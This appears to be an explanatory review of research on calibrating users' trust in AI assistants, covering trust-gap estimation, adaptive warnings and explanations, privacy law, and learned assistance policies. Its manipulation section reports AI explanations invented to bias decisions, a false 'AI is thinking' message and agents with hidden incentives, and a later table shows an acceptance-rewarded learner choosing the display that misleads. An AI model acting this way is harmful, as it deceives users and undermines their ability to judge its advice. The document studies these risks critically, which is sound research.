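To judge whether a user trusts it too much, a system must estimate both the user's trust and how much trust it deserves. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that makes both estimates, compares them and responds when they differ. Fifteen participants used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 logged steps.

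The human side starts from a questionnaire about the participant's attitudes to AI. At each step, the participant accepts or rejects the chatbot's response and rates its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and the importance of the task. On their own, the decisions would give a trust estimate of

$$\frac{r + 2p}{r + s + 2}$$

where *r* is the number of acceptances so far, *s* the number of rejections, and *p* a starting assumption between 0 and 1. With eight acceptances, two rejections and *p* = 0.5, the result is 9/12, or 0.75. This is the Beta model with acceptances in place of the system's successes and equal weights for good and bad. CRiDiT combines it with the ratings, giving the decisions about 85% of the weight.

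The machine estimate depends on a human observer who intervenes without the participants' knowledge. Before the chatbot answers, the observer can mark a positive or negative event, rate its severity, and add instructions that introduce or correct a flaw. A positive event starts with 0.7 of its weight on "trustworthy", 0.1 on "untrustworthy" and 0.2 undecided. A negative event swaps the first two numbers. CRiDiT adjusts these weights for severity and merges them with earlier evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows some of the evidence to stay undecided. The machine estimate is the weight on "trustworthy" plus half of the undecided weight.

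CRiDiT then calculates a signed gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{human trust estimate} - \text{machine trustworthiness estimate}$$

If the gap is above a threshold, CRiDiT classes the user as over-trusting and shows a warning to check the output. If it is equally far below zero, CRiDiT classes the user as under-trusting and shows a message that the system generally performs well. The thresholds were 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring, with lower values for work considered riskier so that CRiDiT would respond sooner.

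The table follows one participant with no legal background through eight of the ten steps in a legal session.

| Step | What happened | Human trust | Machine trustworthiness | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionnaire completed | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | Observer introduced a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | Participant's trust rose | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
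| 5 | Observer introduced another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
| 6 | Participant's trust fell | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |
| 8 | Observer prompted a correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |
| 9 | Participant noticed an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Under-trust |
| 10 | Trust recovered after an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

The largest gap, at step 5, is an artefact of timing. CRiDiT lowers the machine estimate when the observer marks the flaw, but updates the human estimate only after the participant has read and rated the answer. At step 5 the participant had not yet seen the flawed answer, and their trust fell as soon as they saw it. The same delay makes step 4 more worrying than it looks, because trust rose there after the first flawed answer.

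Across all sessions, the estimate of human trust did not change after 16 of 25 such degradations. Ding and colleagues conclude that participants tolerated most flaws without revising their trust. But under the published formula, nearly any new acceptance or rejection should change the estimate at least slightly. The unchanged estimates therefore suggest that many steps added no new decision to the count, in which case they are poor evidence of what participants noticed.

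Estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps, where CRiDiT warned users to check the output, so the warning seems to have done little on its own. However, the estimate also stayed the same on 19 of 29 calibrated steps, where CRiDiT showed no warning. It changes so rarely that it is only a crude test of whether a warning works.

Corrections narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the observer used them, by raising the machine estimate. The estimate rose because the observer counts a correction as positive evidence. The participant's trust also rose on three of the six steps. Raising the machine estimate is a reasonable way to close the gap if the answer really has improved, but it doesn't teach anyone to be more careful.

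### Where CRiDiT's numbers come from

The starting value of 0.925 is the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Starting values for human trust, which came from the questionnaires, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. All 15 sessions therefore began in under-trust, even though participants said they were fairly inclined to trust the chatbot (5.0 out of 7 on average). A participant would have needed to average more than 6 out of 7 to start as calibrated. Higher scores for privacy concern and risk aversion also *raised* estimated trust, because CRiDiT did not reverse-score those items.

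A chatbot's score on general knowledge is a poor predictor of how well it will classify evidence in an employment dispute. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from its performance on the same type of task, or leaving the state undefined until there is enough evidence.

The other weights have even less evidence to support them. Ding and colleagues chose 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the adjustment for severity, because these values produced plausible behaviour in pilot sessions. They did not derive the values from data or test how different ones would change the results. The observer's marks are also judgements, made about an intervention before the chatbot writes its answer, so the machine estimate does not measure the quality of that answer.

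A threshold of 0.06 is very fine given how uncertain both sides are. The median absolute gap was 0.148, and 103 of the 144 steps fell outside the thresholds. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the smallest share of steps outside it, because their gaps happened to be smaller. This is the reverse of what the designers intended.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should compare the evidence behind the two estimates, not just subtract one number from the other. A gap of 0.15 could arise because the user missed an error, the observer was too harsh or the two scales don't match, and each cause calls for a different response. They present CRiDiT as a testbed for finding such design faults, and it has done that well. The study had 15 participants and the observer chose the interventions, so it can't show how users in general respond to flaws or warnings.

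### Trust, self-doubt or fatigue

More data would not solve the deeper problem that different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. The user in the earlier example accepts 90% of suggestions when trust is high and 50% when it is low. But a user with low trust might also accept 90% when tired. If all three states are equally likely at the start, five acceptances in a row raise the probability of high trust to 49%, compared with 95% in the two-state model. Even a thousand acceptances could not raise it above 50%, because high trust and fatigue lead to the same acceptance rate.

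Low self-confidence can mislead a system in the same way. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the disbelievers rated their self-confidence 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the people whose trust followed the model. Some of the disbelievers' checking may therefore have come from self-confidence. Chung and Yang left behaviour out of their trust measure partly because workload and self-confidence would distort it.

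Other studies also find mismatches between trust and behaviour. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (a correlation of 0.01). The survey measured each with a single question and relied on people's own accounts of their checking, so it can't rule out a weak link. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, largely because approaching an expert was socially harder.

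A single score would also give someone with both high trust and high distrust the same middling result as someone with no strong feelings about the system. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measured trust and distrust separately, which supports the view that Visser and colleagues draw on.

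Extra information can separate some of these explanations. A system could occasionally ask users how confident they are in their own answers, to help identify self-doubt. It could also compare a user's decisions early and late in a long session, since a rise in acceptance with no change in the tasks points to fatigue. Occasional direct questions about trust also help, as Guo and Yang's results show, although Biswas and colleagues give reason to doubt that the answers track every change. Alternatively, a designer can skip estimating trust and look for cases where users rely on the system even though it is likely to do worse than they would.

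### The privacy cost of a trust profile

A running trust estimate attached to someone's account is a profile of that person. It can show which tasks they feel unsure about, how often they check their work and whether they get careless when tired. An employer might want to use it in appraisals, and a company selling through an AI assistant could use it to find the customers least likely to question a recommendation.

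A profile might also reflect personality. Chung and Yang found that disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and oscillators on extraversion, but the differences were small. Disbelievers averaged 3.1 out of 5 for neuroticism, compared with 2.7 for people whose trust followed the model. Using seven traits, Chung and Yang predicted a person's trust type correctly 70% of the time, about as often as if they had always guessed the largest group. Unlike that guess, their method did identify some disbelievers and oscillators.

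The amount of data a system needs depends on the model. The Beta model needs only two totals for each type of task. These could stay on the user's device, and the software could delete each decision after counting it. The model of Li and colleagues also uses age, gender and education, and CRiDiT requires asking people about their aversion to risk. Research with these richer models has not yet proved much about trust itself, so a developer would need a good reason to collect the extra data.

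In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a profile linked to an identifiable person as personal data, even if software inferred everything in it. Its definition of profiling includes automated predictions about a person's behaviour, reliability or performance at work. Users can ask to see such a profile, and the provider must have a lawful basis for keeping it, tell users what it is for, and delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose.

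Consent is one lawful basis, but it has to be a real choice about this particular use, so including it in general terms of service is not enough. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Employers can seldom rely on it, because staff may not feel free to refuse. A provider can instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in showing well-timed warnings, but it must weigh that interest against those of its users, who have a right to object.

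The purpose for which a company collects data also limits how it can use the data later. If it collects override rates to adjust warnings, it can't simply pass them to managers for appraisals. The GDPR is stricter still about decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Showing an extra warning would hardly count as such a decision, but automatically disciplining an employee for approving too many wrong answers probably would.

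Telling users about the profile can make it less accurate. Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people stopped responding spontaneously once they expected a system to analyse them. An employee who knows that quick approvals look careless may wait ten seconds before clicking "accept", without reading any more of the answer than before.

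## Changing explanations and warnings when trust looks wrong

A system can warn people who rely on it too much without measuring their trust precisely. It only has to detect when they hand over a task that they would probably do better themselves. Okamura and Yamada turned this idea into a simple rule in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020). Earlier designers had mostly tried to prevent poor calibration by constantly displaying information about the system. Okamura and Yamada wanted to correct poor calibration after it occurred, because someone who always relies on a system may never see the evidence that would change their mind.

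### Warning users who would do better themselves

The rule uses four probabilities:

- $P_{\text{auto}}$ is the chance that the system does the task correctly.
- $P_{\text{trust}}$ is the user's estimate of that chance.
- $P_{\text{man}}$ is the chance that the user does the task correctly by hand.
- $\hat{P}_{\text{man}}$ is the user's estimate of their own chance.

A user over-trusts the system when

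$$P_{\text{trust}} > \hat{P}_{\text{man}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}$$

A user over-trusts the system when they think it is better at the task but are actually better themselves. Under-trust is the reverse. Okamura and Yamada infer what the user thinks from what the user chooses, since someone who hands a task to the system presumably expects it to do better. The designer has to estimate the user's and the system's actual success rates another way, such as from trial runs.

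This definition does not cover every mismatch between trust and trustworthiness. Suppose a user knows they are right 75% of the time and believes a system is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 85% of the time. The user's trust is too high, but choosing the system is still the better decision, so the rule gives no warning.

Because one bad choice could be a slip, the system warns users only if they wrongly choose automation at the current checkpoint and also did so at one or both of the previous two.

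Okamura and Yamada tested the rule online with a simulated drone that inspected a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the accuracy of automatic inspection fell to 50%, while people who examined the images themselves were right 86% of the time. An on-screen gauge showed the automatic inspection's reliability throughout, including the drop.

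One group never received a warning. The others received one of four cues just after they chose automatic inspection: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone off the route and ran out of time, which left 116 to analyse.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy, storm |
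|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people mostly kept using the automatic inspection, even though the screen had darkened and the gauge had dropped. Their small shift towards inspecting by hand was not statistically significant. All four groups given cues shifted significantly, but only the group with the written message inspected by hand significantly more than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the user's choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

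The differences in accuracy were not significant, but they were about the size one would expect. If people inspect 63% of images by hand with 86% accuracy and leave the rest to a system that is right half the time, they should get about 73% right. If they inspect only 22% by hand, they should get about 58% right.

The gauge's failure suggests that a permanent reliability display may not keep trust calibrated. Okamura and Yamada think participants may have seen the gauge without working out what it meant for their choice, and might have worked it out in a longer experiment.

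The researchers controlled the weather in the experiment, so they knew exactly when people would do better by hand. The results show that people respond to a correct, well-timed warning, but an AI assistant would first have to work out when to give one.

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, reports two further experiments. In one, 70 people inspected potholes while the weather changed twice, and the written message appeared for both under-trust and over-trust. Among those who started in good weather, people who received warnings inspected 19% of images by hand at first, 50% in the storm, and 22% after it cleared. Those without warnings stayed between 23% and 28%. Among those who started in a storm, however, people without warnings inspected 63% by hand when a second storm arrived, close to the 71% for people with warnings. Warnings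 may therefore help people learn sooner what they would eventually learn on their own.

In the other experiment, 32 people steered a drone along a course and could take over from the autopilot at any time. People who received warnings flew by hand 74% of the time in bad weather and about half the time in good weather. Those without warnings didn't significantly change how much they flew by hand. The group with warnings also stayed about a metre closer to the course on average, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

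Okamura notes that the method suits repeated tasks that both the person and the system can do, and where performance matters most. It would not suit a patient who consults an AI doctor, because the patient can't make the diagnosis themselves. Many uses of AI assistants have the same problem. Someone who needs a translation from a language they can't read will do better with a mediocre translator than without one, so the rule would never trigger a warning, however poor the translation.

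People also use automation to save effort. A driver may accept slightly worse driving to read a book. Okamura proposed replacing the success rates with expected utilities, which could include the value of the driver's time, but did not test this version.

### Showing a cue only when it should help

Even a correct warning is a nuisance if the user would have chosen well without it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system called Pred-RC that predicts what a cue would change before showing it. For each task, it estimates the probability *r* that the user will rely on the AI, once with the cue and once without. It compares both figures with *p*, the probability that the AI will succeed, and shows the cue if

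$$|r_{\text{without}} - p| - |r_{\text{with}} - p| > \text{threshold}$$

In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 66% chance that the user would rely on the AI with the cue and a 35% chance without the cue. The cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of reliance from 50 percentage points to 19, so Pred-RC showed it, and the user correctly chose the AI. Pred-RC shows fewer cues when the threshold for showing them is higher.

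The task was to read distorted text in 60 images, and the cue was the AI's confidence. The AI read some styles of image well and others badly, and its overall accuracy was about 50%. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the prediction model on 151 people who had seen cues at random moments. The model predicted up to 82% of their choices correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people and scored how well these participants gave the AI the images it could read and kept the rest for themselves.

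When cues came at random, people's scores fell as the cues became rarer, but with Pred-RC the scores stayed roughly level. This suggests that a system can leave out many cues without much harm if it chooses the right ones. The effect was small, though, and the comparison group was the earlier training sample, not people randomly assigned in the same experiment.

Pred-RC can wrongly predict whether someone will use the AI. One participant watched the AI fail three times in a row and then stopped using it. Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI for the next image, with or without a cue, so it didn't show one. The AI would have read that image correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually meant that the AI would do well, and too little to the failures the participant had just seen.

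A more basic flaw, which Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge, is that Pred-RC doesn't account for the user's skill. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the user 84%, the user should do every such task by hand, but Pred-RC would aim for a 70% chance of the user relying on the AI. Okamura and Yamada's rule handles this case because it compares the AI with the user.

### Explanations for and against the AI's advice

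Fixed warnings give a user no reason to think a particular answer is wrong, and those that Ding and colleagues tested seemed to do little on their own. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead varied the AI's explanations with the user's trust. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons why its advice was right, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why its advice might be wrong.

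Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People without special training answered school science questions with two options, and got 67% right on their own. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients, and got 74% right on their own. Researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. One version was right 71% of the time and reported its confidence accurately. The other, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time and overconfident.

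Srinivasan and Thomason first confirmed that trust affects reliance. They looked only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

They then compared users who saw no explanations, users who always saw them, and users who saw them only when their trust was low (4 or below) or high (9 or 10). The supporting explanations were three or four sentences long. The counter-explanations still supported the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons for doubt. In one example, the AI diagnosed laryngitis but noted that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

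The table shows the effect of adaptive explanations, compared with none, when trust was low or high. The ranges cover the two groups and both versions of the AI. Combined errors are the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it targets | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
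| Combined errors | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

Users who received both kinds, each at the appropriate level of trust, did better overall than users who received only one.

Explanations worked less well when they appeared every time. Supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall, and people answering science questions with the well-calibrated AI rejected more correct advice when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these users had seen too many persuasive explanations for wrong answers and stopped believing them. Counter-explanations also helped less when they were always present. With the overconfident AI, users with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none.

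Users with high trust also made fewer reliance errors when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before choosing. For users with low trust, the researchers displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but this did not reduce their errors or improve their accuracy.

The final experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each science question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. The supporting explanation was the reasoning from one attempt that reached that answer. The counter-explanation came from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Final accuracy at these moments rose from 58% to 68%.

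These effects are large, but they come from small groups. Each group had 20 or 30 members, and in most groups fewer than ten of them had at least three relevant cases at low or high trust. The explanations also affected users' later trust, and therefore which moments counted as low or high, so the groups were not strictly comparable at those moments. Users also had to wait 15 seconds when they saw a supporting explanation, and some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

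The thresholds don't account for how good the AI is. A trust rating of 9 triggers a counter-explanation even if the AI is almost always right and the user is not. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's trustworthiness in future.

### The problem of knowing when to step in

All these results depended on users rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried estimating trust from the history of each session instead. They tested five estimates: the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, the gap between the AI's accuracy and the user's, two running averages of successes and failures, and a regression model they trained on 45 earlier sessions.

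None of the methods estimated trust well. In 30 new sessions, their estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.25 to 0.51. The researchers also scored how well each method detected moments of low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. No method scored above 0.50, even though they all had access to the correct answer to every problem.

A system that relied on such estimates would often give a counter-explanation to someone who already doubted it, or a supporting one to someone who already trusted it. Explanations that always appeared had poor results, which suggests these mistakes could cancel much of the benefit.

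Asking users directly seems more promising, at least in short sessions. On the science questions, people who had to report their trust got 62% right, and people who didn't got 60%. Their reliance was also similar, so being asked did not seem to change their behaviour. On tasks where a system has good estimates of its own accuracy and the user's, it could instead use Okamura and Yamada's rule, which needs no trust rating. A system could also learn from past sessions when to offer help, but it would still need some measure of whether the help had worked.

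### When adaptation becomes manipulation

A system that can predict how an explanation will affect someone can choose explanations for their effect, whether or not they are true. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed how easily this can happen. They trained models to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice and explanation on four tasks, including guessing someone's income and whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations scored how much each fact, such as age or occupation, counted for or against a conclusion.

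Li and Yin then used the models to find scores that would push people towards a chosen answer. They started from random numbers and adjusted them until the models predicted that people would give that answer. The scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but they did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

Invented explanations meant to bias people, for example towards judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, made decisions significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Those meant to make people more accurate significantly improved accuracy, also in three of the four. People found both kinds as transparent and useful as genuine explanations.

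Better decisions therefore don't prove that a system has informed its users. Users of the helpful version got more answers right, as they wanted, but they also formed false beliefs about how the AI works. They may carry those beliefs into tasks where nobody has adjusted the explanations to help them. They also can't tell whether the system is helping or misleading them, because both kinds of explanation look the same.

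Srinivasan and Thomason say they do not condone manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs, but some of their own methods come close to it. They told GPT-4o to write a convincing argument for every possible answer, "even if you don't believe" it is correct, so when the simulated AI was wrong and the user's trust was low, the user saw a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The explanations in the test with the Llama model were more honest, because both kinds came from the model's own attempts at the question. If all ten attempts agreed, the model gave no counter-explanation.

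The "AI is thinking" message didn't help, and it was false, since no extra reasoning took place. The forced pause needed no false claim because users had to do the thinking. Delays alone can still change how people see an answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used the same chatbot with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. They rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20 (5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.1). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% attributed it to the AI thinking or processing. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. A false thinking message may therefore make an answer seem more carefully considered without helping people decide whether to accept it.

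*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies four factors in definitions of manipulation, which are whether the system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, intends to change it, acts covertly, and causes harm. The thinking message was covert and meant to change behaviour, but it probably did little harm. People who think manipulation requires harm would excuse it, but those who object mainly to covert influence would not.

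A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps users tell right advice from wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where people had first disagreed with an AI. With a written explanation, people who had never used AI switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so its correctness made little difference. People who had used AI before switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong, which is more discriminating but still far from reliable.

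Choosing what to show based on trust can also give users a one-sided view, even if every statement is true. Under Srinivasan and Thomason's rules, two doctors looking at the same patient and the same AI diagnosis could get opposite arguments because one had rated their trust at 3 and the other at 9. A system could reduce this problem by letting both doctors open either argument and using trust only to decide which one to display first.

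No screen can show everything, so designers have to choose what to show, and a display meant to make users more careful could make them check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with an AI that showed its uncertainty in different ways. When it highlighted uncertain words, people agreed with it more often than when it showed no uncertainty. When it gave a score for each step of its reasoning, they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. Neither display reliably improved accuracy.

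### Whether to tell users

Okamura's design hides the adaptation from users. A separate AI monitors the user's choices and issues the warnings, and the dissertation argues that users' trust in this monitor can't be a problem because they "are not aware that it exists." This avoids the question of whether the monitor deserves trust. If its estimates are wrong, it will push people towards worse choices, and they won't know that the monitor is the cause. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

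Telling users that a system changes its explanations and warnings to adjust their trust may lower that trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to signal to people outside. Participants who knew that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive to influence them. An interface that exposed the agent's manipulative tactics made the agent less persuasive and lowered trust in its advice. By the end of the study, trust in AI in general had also fallen, even among people who learned of the hidden incentive only after the conversation.

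It is good for users to trust a manipulative agent less. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) has the same goal as Lee and See, which is appropriate reliance. By that standard, a disclosure that lowers trust is a problem only if people then reject good advice. That could happen with an honest system if users take "we adjust explanations to your trust" as an admission of trickery. Neither experiment tested that kind of disclosure, so the size of the risk is unknown.

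A specific disclosure would probably alarm people less than a general one, and would be more useful. An assistant could say, "You have accepted the last ten answers without opening a source, so here is the strongest reason to doubt this one." The user would know what triggered the message and could judge whether it was fair. Someone who had checked the answers elsewhere could ignore it and correct the system's record.

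## Learning from past interactions when and how to assist

Most of the warnings and explanations described so far follow rules that designers wrote in advance, such as giving a counter-explanation whenever a user rates their trust at 9 or 10. A system can instead learn from past interactions which form of help works best in each situation. This learned rule is called a *policy*. Designers no longer have to guess the right threshold, but they still have to define a good result, and the system will learn to give whatever help scores best by that definition.

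### Contextual bandits

The simplest way to learn such a policy is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to split their coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. A *contextual* bandit also gets some information about each round before it chooses. For an AI assistant, each round has four steps:

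1. Observe the case, such as the question and its topic.
2. Choose a form of help, such as no help, a recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation.
3. See the reward, such as 1 if the user's final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Update the estimate of how well that form of help works in similar cases.

The system sees results only for the help it gave. If a user gets a biology question right after seeing a recommendation, the system doesn't find out whether they would have got it right alone. So it has to *explore*, by sometimes choosing help that doesn't look best. Suppose a user has been right on seven of ten biology questions with a recommendation and one of two without. Two questions are too few to judge by. Many algorithms therefore add a bonus to options with little data, and the bonus shrinks as evidence builds up.

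Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that learns a separate policy for helping each new user. One version looks up the most similar earlier cases and compares the user's error rates under each form of help. In one test, 30 people identified animals in 100 images. Modiste could show nothing, a model's prediction, or how a group of experts had labelled the image. The researchers had corrupted the images so that the model was useful for some animals and the experts for others. Over the last ten images, people using the similar-cases version made significantly fewer errors than people who always got the same form of help. They also did better than people whose help followed a majority vote of ten policies learned from others. Each group had only five people.

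In the other test, 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without answers from a 2022 language model. Most people did better with the model, and Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answers. But it learned to hide them on mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics. Current models are much better at mathematics, so there would be less to personalise.

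Personalising help is worthwhile only if users need different help. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) used data from an online tutoring system to compare policies that personalised feedback by each student's ability and response time with policies that chose the best feedback for students overall. The simpler, non-personalised policies may achieve similar results and learn faster.

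### Rewarding acceptance or outcomes

Modiste could check every decision against the correct answer. Most deployed assistants can't, but they can record whether the user accepted a suggestion, so acceptance is a tempting substitute for correctness.

Suppose an assistant is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Display A gives a confident recommendation, and Display B adds the strongest reason for doubt.

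| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 775 of 800 | 740 of 800 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 175 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 88% |

A learner rewarded for acceptance earns an average of 0.95 with Display A and 0.80 with Display B, so it picks A. A learner rewarded for correct decisions earns 0.80 with A and 0.88 with B, so it picks B. With A, users do no better than the assistant would alone. Mixing the two rewards helps only if acceptance makes up less than about 35% of the total, because above that the learner still picks A.

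Acceptance can still help a system decide when to stay quiet. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, developed a rule for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Even a suggestion that the programmer rejects takes time to read, so an editor should show one only if

$$P(\text{accept}) > \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time if rejected} - \text{editing time if accepted}}$$

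For example, suppose a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 4 seconds to check, and the programmer would need 30 seconds to write the code or 10 seconds to edit the suggestion. Showing it takes 5 seconds and accepting it saves 20, so it is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above 5/20, or 25%.

Mozannar and colleagues could not predict well how long programmers would take to check a suggestion, so they used a fixed threshold for the predicted chance of acceptance. A first model uses only the programmer's existing code and recent behaviour. If its prediction is confident enough, the system decides whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates one. Otherwise, a second model also uses the suggestion itself.

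Mozannar and colleagues tested the rule on records of about 169,000 suggestions to 535 programmers at Microsoft. One setting would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A stricter setting would have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. Programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, so the stricter setting would have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted, and the first setting about 6%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stricter setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Subtracting all the hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted gives about 38%.

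No programmer worked with the full rule in this test, although GitHub later adopted a minimal version. Whether programmers accept a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. When 21 programmers labelled their own activity, such as thinking or reading documentation, adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. Editors do not normally log this information.

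Acceptance works less well for deciding *which* suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used a model to predict which fragment programmers would be most likely to accept. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment for over 60 problems was no longer than a fifth of the full solution. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. A short fragment contains less that could be wrong, but it saves the programmer less work. This bias is consistent with GitHub's later concern about short, simple suggestions, and a similar problem can arise when developers train the assistant itself on users' approval.

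### When today's help changes tomorrow's user

A basic contextual bandit evaluates each choice by its immediate reward. Reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so it can account for how today's help changes the user. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an algorithm that chooses tests for a doctor, who then estimates a patient's risk.

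Three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting the risk. The doctor interprets the second test correctly but gives the first a weight of 0.8 and the third a weight of 0.15. Each test the doctor uses adds the square of the difference between the true weight and the doctor's weight to the expected error. Each test the doctor doesn't use adds the square of its true weight. With all three tests, the error is

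$$(0.3-0.8)^2 + 0^2 + (0.1-0.15)^2 = 0.2525$$

Without the first test, it is 0.3² + 0.05², or 0.0925. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore leave out the most informative test, because the doctor badly misreads it.

Now suppose the doctor learns the correct weight of a test after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. Without the first test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns how to weigh that test. Leaving the test out still gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but including it gives a lower total over three (0.2525 against 0.2725). The right choice depends on how quickly people learn and how much the designer values future decisions, and in an emergency the doctor's current understanding may matter most.

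In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to optimise both the accuracy of people's decisions and how much they learned about the task. People chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, for example someone who wanted to become more flexible. An AI could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request. The method for choosing among these was *offline*, meaning it learned from earlier sessions instead of experimenting on new users.

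It used Q-learning, which keeps a value *Q* for each form of help *a* in each situation *s*. After each decision, it updates that value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation, *α* controls how fast the values change, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. The policy for accuracy used *γ* = 0, so only the immediate reward counted and the policy was in effect a contextual bandit. The policy for learning used *γ* = 0.99 and a reward based on people's unaided answers to later test questions.

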